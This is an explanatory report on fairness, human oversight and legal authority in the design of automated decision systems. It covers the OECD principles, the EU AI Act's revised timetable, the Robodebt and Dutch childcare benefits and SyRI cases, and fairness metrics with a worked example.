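# Fairness, human intervention and the rule of law in AI system design: what the principles require in practice

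## What the principles say and which parts are now law

Governments that set out principles for artificial intelligence (AI) tend to ask that AI systems treat people fairly, that people can step in when a system goes wrong, and that whoever uses a system stays within the law and answers to it. These demands matter most where a system helps to make decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview, a loan or a welfare payment. The usual reference point is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of 38 mostly wealthy countries, which calls it the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD's Council adopted the text in May 2019, updated the definition of an AI system in 2023 and revised the principles in May 2024. The definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its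 input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, so it includes both credit-scoring models and chatbots.

### The wording of principle 1.2

OECD principle 1.2 covers fairness, human control and the rule of law. The OECD asks "AI actors", meaning everyone with an active part in building or running a system, to respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values from the system's design to its retirement. It lists fairness among those values, alongside non-discrimination, privacy, dignity and labour rights. It also asks them to put in place "mechanisms and safeguards" for this purpose, "such as capacity for human agency and oversight".

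The OECD's 2019 text used the phrase "capacity for human determination" here. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) compares the two versions and finds substantial amendments in principle 1.2 and mostly minor ones elsewhere. The principle's heading changed from "Human-centred values and fairness" to one that begins with the rule of law. "Non-discrimination and equality" moved to the front of the list of values. The safeguards now have to address uses outside a system's intended purpose and misuse, whether deliberate or not.

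That last addition matters in practice. Suppose a benefits agency buys a risk score meant to pick out files for a closer look, and its caseworkers gradually start treating a high score as proof of fraud. Even if the model works exactly as its builders intended, under the 2024 wording the people responsible for the system should also have safeguards against this misuse.

The change from "determination" to "agency and oversight" is harder to interpret. "Determination" suggests that a person decides the matter, while "oversight" can arguably be satisfied by having someone watch a system that decides on its own, provided that person can intervene. The OECD gave no reason for the change when it listed the aims of the revision, so there is little basis for calling it a retreat. The new wording suits systems that make thousands of decisions an hour, and a builder could read it as permission to move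 people from deciding to supervising. But the OECD strengthened human control elsewhere in the same revision. Principle 1.4 now calls for mechanisms by which people can override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

In principle 1.2, the OECD calls for safeguards that are "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art". Summaries often say instead that systems should allow human intervention "where necessary", a phrase that appears in neither version of the Recommendation nor on the OECD's *AI principles* web page. The OECD's standard is a little more demanding, since it presupposes some safeguard in every case. Read strictly, however, it does not require human oversight, which the text introduces with "such as" as one example of a safeguard. The OECD left builders and lawmakers to work out when a person must be able to step in, what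 that person needs to see, and how much power they should have.

### What each demand asks for

Fairness concerns a system's results. A system should not treat people worse because of the group they belong to, and its mistakes should not fall disproportionately on one group without good reason. Unfairness is usually visible only across many cases. For example, a single refusal cannot show whether a lender turns down women more often than equally reliable men.

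*Human intervention* is a single act in which a person changes, reverses or halts what a system does. *Human oversight* is broader and covers all the arrangements by which people monitor a system and can correct, override or stop it. A bank can have elaborate oversight on paper and almost no interventions, which may mean that the system is very good or that nobody is really checking its decisions.

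The rule of law requires that those who hold power exercise it under known legal rules and without arbitrariness, and that people can challenge them before an independent body. Applying this principle to an AI system means examining the organisation behind it rather than the model: what entitles the organisation to decide, which rule it applied, and who can overturn the result.

The OECD had reason to group fairness, human intervention and the rule of law, because each covers failures that the others leave open. A caseworker with full power to reverse decisions sees one file at a time and will not notice a disparity spread over ten thousand files. Equal error rates for men and women do not help an applicant whose file contains someone else's debt. A court could help that applicant, but only if somebody kept a record of what the system did. The Committee on Equality and Non-Discrimination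 of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, was considering this combination of problems when it warned that AI can make discrimination "more systematic, faster, less visible and more difficult to challenge". The requirements can also conflict. For example, a reviewer who is free to depart from a system's recommendations can do so more often for applicants who resemble the reviewer.

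### From a value to evidence

Values such as fairness and the rule of law are too abstract to build or test directly, so turning them into a working system takes several steps. Lawmakers turn the value into a legal rule. Designers turn the rule into a *design requirement*, a property the system must have, stated precisely enough to test. Someone tests the system against that requirement, and after launch someone collects evidence from its use, because systems and the people around them behave differently with real cases.

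When a bank uses a scoring model to refuse loans, human intervention is valuable because a person can correct a wrong refusal. In the EU, the legal rules include Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems, and the data protection rules on automated decisions. Neither specifies what a loan officer's screen must show. A design requirement could be that, before any refusal letter goes out, an officer can open the file, see the data and the factors that weighed most, and change the result without a manager's approval. The bank could test this by mixing 40 files with known errors into 1,000 real ones and counting how many the officers correct (a *seeded-error test*). The evidence from use would be the number of refusals that officers reverse over the following year, compared with the number that customers later get reversed on appeal. If officers reverse 2 and appeals reverse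 300, officers are failing to correct wrong refusals even though the bank has met its design requirement.

The same steps are harder to apply to fairness. The legal rule is the ban on discrimination. The requirement might be that, among applicants who would have repaid, the model refuses men and women at rates no more than two percentage points apart. The bank can test this on past loans, but it cannot easily check it once the model is in use, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It helps if the designer knows which evidence will be hard to get before choosing the requirement.

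The rule of law applies less directly to a private bank than to a government office, but the same steps work. The value to protect is a refused customer's ability to contest the decision. Credit and data protection laws set rules on what information customers receive and how they can challenge a decision. The requirement could be that the bank can reconstruct any refusal two years later, including the data and model version used. The test is to try reconstructing a random sample of old refusals. The evidence is the complaints that an outside body upholds.

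Two people can agree on the facts about this bank and still disagree about whether it "has human oversight", because one is thinking of the legal rule and the screen design and the other of the number of reversals.

### Who does what, and where the person stands

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, who uses it professionally. If a software company sells a scoring model to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own model and puts it into service is both. The division matters because the provider decides what a bank officer can see and do in the system, while the deployer decides how many files the officer has to clear in a day.

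A *high-risk AI system* is one in a category to which the EU has attached design duties. A system qualifies if it serves one of the uses listed in the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives software that sorts job applications, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. A system also qualifies if it is a safety component, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery, of a product that other EU law already regulates and that needs an outside assessment. The classification depends on the use rather than the technique, so a simple scoring model can be high-risk while a far more capable model that drafts marketing copy is not. A provider can treat a system with a listed use as not high-risk if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk of harm, but it must document that assessment, register the system and hand over the assessment if an authority asks for it.

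Engineers and lawyers describe the human's position in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data and acts on it. With a person *in the loop*, the system's output has no effect until the person approves it, as when a model recommends refusal and an officer decides. With a person *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while someone monitors it and can step in, as when refusals go out automatically and an officer watches the totals and can halt the refusals. With people *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene before the effect occurs.

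These labels describe a person's position in the process, not whether the person does anything. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. An officer who has seen the model get 500 files right is strongly tempted to approve the next one unchecked. Lawyers therefore use a stricter test, *meaningful human involvement*, which requires that the person had the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different decision. A decision that fails this test is a *solely automated decision*, even if a person clicked "approve".

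### What binds today

The OECD AI principles are part of a Recommendation, which the OECD classes as "not legally binding". It describes Recommendations as a political commitment, with an expectation that governments will do their best. A borrower who is refused a loan therefore cannot sue the bank for breaching principle 1.2. The principles take effect through the laws and policies that governments model on them. By the OECD's count, governments had reported more than 1,000 policy initiatives in over 70 jurisdictions by May 2023, though these may be anything from statutes to strategy papers.

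The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024 and presents it as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. Its principles overlap heavily with the OECD's, including on equality and non-discrimination, transparency and oversight, and accountability. It goes further on remedies by requiring states that join to ensure that affected people get enough information to challenge a decision made with AI, or substantially based on it, and can complain to a competent authority. States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence at all.

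The convention is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Canada. Signatories take on the treaty's obligations only by ratifying it, and only the EU had done so, on 15 May 2026. Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council of Europe's 46 member states. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. At least four more ratifications are needed, including at least three from member states, because the EU is not one. If all four had arrived in the first days of December 2026, the treaty would have taken effect on 1 April 2027.

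How much the treaty will bind private companies depends on each party's choice. A state can apply the treaty's principles to companies directly, as Norway has declared it will, or take "other measures" to the same end, as Ukraine has. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* cites Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, who concluded that this opt-in design makes the treaty not especially binding and that the national security exemption weakens it further. The legal article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* is more hopeful, arguing that the treaty's principles can guide the interpretation and development of human rights standards. That process does not depend on the opt-in, but it is slow and needs willing courts. The EU declared that it will apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act, supported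 by other EU law. For a private lender in Europe, much of the treaty's force therefore depends on the Act and its timetable.

### The AI Act and its new timetable

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The EU has since moved several of those stages. The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Fazlioglu (2026), in *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The result, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. The main dates are now these:

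| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, among them social scoring |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring (originally 2 August 2026) |
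| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Last date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The postponed part contains most of what matters to a person facing an automated refusal, including the duties on data quality, bias, record-keeping and human oversight. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that the duties that already applied, such as the bans and the obligations for general-purpose models, remain in force. Data protection and discrimination law also still apply to lenders and employers.

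The Act's treatment of older systems may matter as much as its dates. A high-risk system that reaches the market before its start date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, and the legislators explained that one unit is enough to count as reaching the market. A company that sells a single copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it to new customers for years without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities, such as welfare agencies, must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private lender with an old enough model may never have to. Vendors' updates should bring many such tools under the Act in time, though the rule also gives vendors a reason to leave old designs unchanged.

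Other amendments affect fairness and oversight more directly. Testing for bias often requires data on ethnicity, health or other protected characteristics, which EU law otherwise restricts tightly. Until July 2026 the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data for this purpose. Deployers and providers of other systems may now do so too, where it is strictly necessary and under the same safeguards, but the amendment does not require them to look for bias. The Act's training requirement has been weakened. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They must now "take measures to support" it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This eases the burden on small firms, but it also removes one of the few rules already in force that bore on whether the person checking a system understands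 it.

Most of the other changes reduce paperwork and overlap. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a new class of "small mid-cap" companies, with fewer than 750 employees, which get simpler documentation and lower caps on fines. The EU also narrowed the definition of a safety component, moved AI in machinery largely into the law on machines, and gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision of many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer.

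### The case for the delay and against it

The legislators gave two main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties: the *harmonised standards* were late, and many member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the Act. Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law once their reference is published in the EU's Official Journal. The legislators argued that keeping the August 2026 date despite these delays would have added costs that outweighed the benefits. Philip Haynes, a public policy scholar writing in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, sees a broader political argument behind the changes, about how to weigh innovation and competitiveness against public protection.

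The point about standards is fair. A provider can comply without them, but has to guess what an authority will accept as adequate human oversight, for example, and a wrong guess can lead to a redesign or a fine. The legislators' assurance that simplification does not reduce the level of protection is less convincing. It is roughly true of the duties as written, but people assessed by a hiring or credit system during the 16 months from August 2026 to December 2027 will not have that protection, and people assessed by an older system that remains unchanged may never get it.

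Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reported that industry found the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment is largely cosmetic because it gives Brussels more time without fixing the problem. Raposo has a point on the facts, since the amendment changes when the high-risk duties start much more than what they require. Someone who thinks the duties are sound would cite the same fact in the amendment's favour.

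Under the amended timetable, the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready. The legislators urged the Commission to have standards and guidance in place "in due time", but if these are late again, providers will face the same uncertainty in December 2027 that the legislators gave as their reason for moving the date.

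## Checking that the system has legal authority before it is built

The AI Act sets rules for how organisations build and use high-risk systems. It does not give a welfare office the power to reclaim money, or a tax authority the power to investigate a household. That power has to come from other law, usually a statute on social security or tax, and an agency without it cannot make up for the gap with accurate software or attentive staff. A design team can check this before anyone writes code, by answering five questions:

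- Which law permits this decision? A public body needs a legal power to act. A private company may generally do what the law does not forbid, but in the EU it still needs a legal basis for using personal data.
- Does the system apply the test in that law? If a statute bases a benefit on fortnightly income, a system that works from yearly income applies a different test.
- Who has to prove what, and what happens when someone does not reply?
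- Is the intrusion proportionate? This depends on how much data the agency uses, how many innocent people it covers and what the agency gains.
- Could a simpler or less intrusive method do the job?

Each answer can become a design requirement. For example, a team might decide that the system may never create a debt just because someone failed to answer a letter. The team can test this by running 100 invented cases in which nobody answers and checking that the system creates no debts.

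### How Robodebt calculated debts

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, started it in 2015 and pursued payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations.

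People on Australian benefits report their earnings each fortnight, and the benefit falls as earnings rise. DHS could also get each person's yearly earnings from the tax office. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how, under the scheme, DHS spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, DHS invited the person to show that the reports were right, and demanded repayment if they could not.

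Suppose, for example, that someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and then spends 13 fortnights on benefit, correctly reporting no earnings. The yearly total is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those on benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the calculation shows an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight (half of A$850). Over 13 fortnights, this produces a false debt of A$5,525.

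Now suppose someone else earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year and hid it during the 13 fortnights on benefit. That person really does owe A$5,525. Both people have the same yearly total, but a few payslips would be enough to tell them apart. A mismatch was therefore a good reason to ask questions, but it did not prove a debt.

Irregular earnings are common among people on benefits. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. DHS had signs of the problem before launch. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found internal documents from late 2014 in which officials had tested averaging on past records. Averaging increased debts by about 13%, and 94% of the cases tested for 2010–11 ended in an overpayment.

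The Royal Commission concluded that averaging, as DHS used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the income rules of the Social Security Act 1991. Both faults arose because the Act required income to be assessed fortnight by fortnight, and the system did not do this. The program performed the calculation DHS had specified, so testing it against its specification would have found nothing wrong. The law was also workable. The main failure was that the administration chose a rule the law did not contain.

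### Who had to prove the debt

Before Robodebt, DHS officers checked a mismatch with the employer, the recipient or both. DHS could process about 30,000 of the riskiest cases a year this way, but its records for three financial years contained 866,857 mismatches that nobody had followed up. At that pace, clearing the backlog would have taken almost 29 years. Officials expected the automated method to save close to A$1 billion over four years.

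Much of the saving came from making recipients, rather than DHS, do the work of proving what they had earned. In November 2014, an official at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy and law, described the idea as a way to bypass detailed investigation and "place the onus on the individual customer to either accept or challenge the debt". A recipient might then have to find payslips from five years earlier, perhaps from an employer that had closed. DHS had the legal power to ask employers directly but chose not to use it. If the recipient did nothing, DHS continued to rely on the average.

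An agency can reasonably ask people for information that they have and it lacks, and suspend a payment when someone repeatedly ignores a request about current circumstances. But Robodebt treated silence as evidence of a past debt, even though people may not reply because they have moved, are ill or do not understand the letter. A safer design would have used the yearly figure only to choose cases, then obtained fortnightly records before calculating anything.

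Published figures for the damage differ because they count different things. Mortgage Business reported that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. According to The New Daily (2023), the government recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives the number of victims as more than 500,000.

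The government cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid what it had collected. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The total cost to the government now exceeds A$2.4 billion. The government settled without admitting liability, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). Some of the harm cannot be repaired. People went without food, and some died by suicide.

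### What the government's own advisers wrote

On 31 October 2014, DSS asked for internal advice on the averaging proposal. A policy adviser replied a week later that the method "does not accord with legislation, which specifies that employment income is assessed fortnightly". The adviser doubted that an official could validly determine a debt this way and could not see how anyone would defend such a decision in court. On 18 December, a DSS lawyer advised more cautiously that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

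Some DHS officials had taken the opposite view. A DHS summary from October 2014 said that a section of the Act allowed averaging, though it acknowledged that policy was generally to assess income in the period when someone earned it. Competent people can disagree about a statute, which is a good reason to have an independent lawyer settle the question before building anything. DHS did not do so. In a checklist in its draft budget proposal of December 2014, someone had answered "yes" to whether the legal risk had been assessed and "no" to whether legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that any DHS lawyer had been consulted about the draft or the checklist.

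Nobody at DSS told DHS about the advice before Christmas. According to the Royal Commission's reading of the documents, by February 2015 a DHS brief to the social services minister acknowledged that averaging would require a change in the law. But the proposal that a Cabinet committee approved on 25 March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle.

When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017, DSS produced new advice supporting averaging. According to Lawyers Weekly, this advice treated averaging as a "last resort" and cited no legislation or case law. The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was consistent with the law, and it continued until September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, found that parts of the method were not. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that two senior officials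 had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading DSS staff who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it, including the former minister.

The Royal Commission recommended that a budget proposal state whether it needs new legislation to be lawful, and that any legal advice on that point be included when the proposal goes to other agencies and ministers. The proposal should also state whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central law office, has reviewed and agreed with the advice. The Commission also recommended that checklists make clear who advised on which legal risk, and that an agency record its reasons within three months if it leaves legal advice in draft.

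These rules would have made it much harder to omit the 2014 advice, although an official willing to mislead colleagues could also falsify a form. The second opinion from the Australian Government Solicitor is probably the most useful protection, because it comes from outside the department that wants the savings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in March 2026 that the government had implemented the recommendations on the budget process. Wider legislation on automated decisions, which the Royal Commission also recommended, has taken longer. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported on a new federal effort led by the Attorney-General.

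### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the law, the software and the administration all contributed to the harm. Parents can receive an allowance towards childcare costs, which the tax authority's benefits office pays in advance and reclaims if it later finds they were not entitled to it. During the 2010s the office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments that drove many into severe debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

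The software contributed by using a model to score applications for risk and select those that staff should check. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory. The office had a reason to check whether applicants lived in the country lawfully, because entitlement depended on it. But lawful residents without Dutch nationality had the same right to the allowance as citizens, so scoring people by nationality did not match the legal test.

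The demands were large because the office reclaimed the whole year's allowance if parents could not show that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. A hypothetical parent who received €10,000 and fell €500 short on their own contribution would have had to repay all €10,000. The office believed that the statute required this, and for years the Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, agreed. In October 2019 the court changed its position and held that the law allowed the office to reclaim a proportionate amount.

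Without the nationality indicator, the office would still have ruined parents whom it selected for other reasons, and foreign parents would still have faced more checks than Dutch ones if only the recovery rules had been made proportionate. The administration made both problems worse by treating missing paperwork as a sign of fraud and rarely considering the family's circumstances. A proportionality review before launch should therefore follow a case to its end to establish what happens to a person who made a small, honest mistake.

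### SyRI: a system with a statute that was not good enough

Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication) had a statute written for it. SyRI linked records from different public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. Civil society groups challenged it, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

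The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that a government may use new technology for it, but objected to the balance between that aim and the intrusion. The legislation allowed the state to combine 17 broad categories of data, including data on work, debts, housing and health insurance. The state did not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the people affected could verify how it worked. The legislation did not require officials to tell people that the system had processed their data or flagged them. It also did not provide for an adequate independent review of each project before it began.

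The state had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, which the court saw as creating a risk of bias against people with low incomes or a migration background. Because the model was secret, the court also could not establish whether the safeguards prevented such bias. The state argued that disclosure would help fraudsters adapt their behaviour. That is a reasonable argument for withholding exact thresholds, but a weak one for withholding everything from a court or an independent auditor.

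The court found the law at fault. Its ruling did not depend on whether the software was accurate, which remained unknown. Designers may therefore need more than a statute authorising "data analysis to combat fraud". The more data a system combines and the less people can find out about it, the more precise the statute and its safeguards need to be.

Dutch lawyers still disagree about whether a tool that only selects files for checking needs its own statute. *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025), a study of risk selection by Dutch public bodies, summarises the dispute. The data protection authority advised in October 2024 that no specific statute is necessary if legal consequences follow only after meaningful human involvement. Its advice also requires the agency to investigate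 and prevent discrimination beforehand, keep checking for it, avoid other significant effects and tell people about the selection if it is to go without a specific statute.

The legal scholar Çapkurt objects that being selected can itself affect someone considerably, and that the SyRI judgment and the Dutch constitution set strict requirements for legislation that intrudes on private life. The government has adopted the authority's view. A cautious agency would still seek a clear statutory basis for any tool that repeatedly selects the same people for investigation, since a court could well side with Çapkurt.

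### Impact assessments

An *impact assessment* is a study, ideally completed before launch, of whom a system could harm and how the organisation will prevent it. EU data protection law requires one for high-risk uses of personal data, and it must address whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. Article 27 of the AI Act adds a *fundamental rights impact assessment*. The duty applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that deploy most kinds of listed high-risk systems, and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It has been postponed, along with other parts of the Act, and starts in December 2027.

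Under Article 27, the deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system and state how long and how often it will use it. It must identify the groups likely to be affected and the harms they could suffer, explain how human oversight will work, and plan what to do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then reports the results to the supervising authority. These requirements do not include the most basic question from Robodebt, whether the calculation matches the legal test. A deployer could describe income averaging, the people it would likely harm and a complaints line without noting that the statute requires the calculation to use fortnightly income.

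Article 27 would probably not have covered Robodebt anyway. The Act's definition of AI generally leaves out software that only executes rules written by people, and dividing a yearly figure by 26 is such a rule. The same gap matters in the Netherlands, where most of the public bodies in the study by Drouen and colleagues described their selection tools as simple decision trees rather than AI. In February 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported in *Democratische beheersing van algoritmes en AI* that public bodies had registered only 25 of 700 government algorithms as high-risk AI. It partly attributed this to uncertainty about the definition and called for mandatory audits of risky algorithms whether or not they count as AI. Basing audits on risk is the better approach, because a false debt does the same damage whatever technique produced it.

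The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method, which its AI committee adopted in November 2024, starts earlier in the process. It is non-binding guidance for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A team first studies the context, including whether an AI system is a suitable answer to the problem. It then consults the people who may be affected and assesses each possible harm by its severity, reach, reversibility and likelihood. Finally, it plans how to reduce the risks, and it repeats the exercise as the system changes. Consulting welfare recipients could have exposed Robodebt's error quickly, since anyone with seasonal work knows their income varies between fortnights.

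### Whether the assessments are good enough, and what they cost

Article 27 has no track record yet, but Dutch practice with similar assessments gives some idea of what to expect. Drouen and colleagues surveyed 86 public service bodies and held group interviews with 11. Most of those interviewed carried out data protection assessments, and a growing number also assessed the effects of algorithms on human rights. Many did not know how the two kinds of assessment related, how much detail to include or whether to assess connected processes together. They generally had not explicitly considered the risk of discrimination when developing and managing their tools. Some struggled to reconstruct why they had introduced their older tools.

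Organisations do not always know which tools they use. Of the 50 bodies that answered the question, 22% said they used automated risk selection and 10% did not know whether they did. These findings are only indicative, because the response rate was low and the researchers relied on what the bodies told them without examining the tools. The findings may understate the problem, since organisations with poor practices had reason not to respond.

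The main objection to impact assessments is that they delay useful systems, and delay can also harm people, such as families who wait months for a payment that software could have approved in a day. Officials in the Dutch study complained that existing assessments partly overlap and wanted them better integrated. The lawyer Teichmann argues in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the effort should match the severity and uncertainty of the risk, so a simple scheduling tool would get less scrutiny than a fraud model. Neither side has good measurements of how much delay assessments cause or how much harm they prevent.

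The legal part need not take long. DSS had a clear policy warning about Robodebt after 7 days and formal legal advice after 48, while the scheme ran for more than four years. This one disaster supports asking the five legal questions about every system that affects people's rights or money, and reserving the longer studies for systems that can do serious damage, though it cannot show that every assessment is worthwhile.

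The person who receives the answers also needs the power to stop the project. One body told Drouen and colleagues that it abandons a risk profile during development if the data are too poor or nobody can explain a difference between men and women in the results. At DSS, officials who thought the averaging proposal unlawful planned to take it "off the table", but DHS controlled the project and continued with it.

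## Choosing what fairness will mean for the system

Before anyone can explain a difference between men and women in a model's results, someone has to decide which difference to measure. A *fairness measure* is a formula that compares a system's results or errors between groups. Researchers have proposed many, and a system can be fair by one measure and unfair by another that sounds just as reasonable.

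### The main measures, with an example

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to flag claims for investigation and later learns which claims were overpaid. The office compares two groups of 1,000 claimants. The *base rate*, here the share of claims that were overpaid, is 20% in group A and 40% in group B. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the overpaid claims, and 80% of the claims it flags were overpaid.

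| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and overpaid (true positives, TP) | 160 | 320 |
| Flagged but correct (false positives, FP) | 40 | 80 |
| Overpaid but not flagged (false negatives, FN) | 40 | 80 |
| Correct and not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 760 | 520 |

The office can calculate several rates from these counts:

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 20% | 40% |
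| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 5% | 13.3% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 20% | 20% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 4% | 8% |

The model finds overpayments equally well in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable. Yet a correctly paid claimant in group B is 2.7 times as likely to be investigated as one in group A. Whether the model is fair depends on which of these rates ought to be equal.

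**Equal selection rates**, also known as statistical or demographic parity, reflect the view that a benefit or burden should reach groups in equal proportion. This suits decisions such as whom to invite to a training programme, or cases where nobody trusts the records of who is qualified. It suits the benefits office badly because, if the office flagged only 20% of group B, it would find at most half of the overpaid claims there, even if every flag were right.

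**Equal selection rates among the equally qualified** allow for a legitimate difference between groups. The formula is the same, but it counts only people who share the relevant qualification. Suppose a hospital receives applications from 100 women, 60 of them licensed nurses, and 100 men, 30 of them licensed. It interviews only licensed applicants, and half of those. Overall it interviews 30% of the women and 15% of the men, but among licensed applicants the rate is 50% for both. Choosing which qualifications to accept is a value judgement. A nursing licence is easy to defend, but an unbroken work history is much harder because it screens out people who left work to care for children. Comparing only applicants with unbroken histories would hide that effect.

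**Equal false positive rates** reflect the view that an honest claimant should run the same risk of a wrongful investigation whatever group they belong to. This measure suits decisions that impose a burden. With a benefit such as a loan, the bigger worry is usually that qualified people will miss out, so a lender might instead compare true positive rates, counting repayment as the positive outcome. *Equalised odds*, or error rate balance, means that both rates are equal across groups. These measures require knowing the true outcome for people the system did not flag, which an office that investigates only flagged claims never learns.

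**Equal false discovery rates** mean that a flag is equally reliable in each group. This condition is also called *predictive parity*, because each group has the same *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flags that are right. The idea is that equally strong evidence should lead to equal treatment. It suits a manager who has few investigators and wants each investigation to be equally likely to find something.

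**Calibration** applies to scores rather than flags. A score is calibrated if it means the same in each group. Among claims with a score of 30%, for instance, 30% should turn out to be overpaid in both A and B. Calibration suits decisions that depend on the size of a risk, such as setting an interest rate. Equally reliable flags do not guarantee calibrated scores. In the example, 5% of the unflagged claims in group A were overpaid, against 13.3% in group B, so "not flagged" means something different in each group.

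The *false positive share* is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number in the whole group, so it shows how much wrongful investigations affect a community. Amsterdam used it for a welfare model. It is easy to explain to residents, but it can look low because few people in the group were paid correctly, and only they can be wrongly flagged.

### Why the rates cannot all be equal

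The gap in false positive rates follows from the other numbers. Let *p* be a group's base rate and *N* its size. The number of true positives is TPR × *p* × *N*. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who should not be flagged gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A this is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. For group B only the first factor changes, from 0.25 to 0.667, and the result is 13.3%.

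In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this identity to prove that when base rates differ between groups, a system whose flags are equally reliable across groups cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The only useful exception is a system that never flags anyone wrongly, since its false positive rate is zero in every group. The result applies to a yes-or-no flag at a given cut-off, and it allows either error rate alone to be equal across groups.

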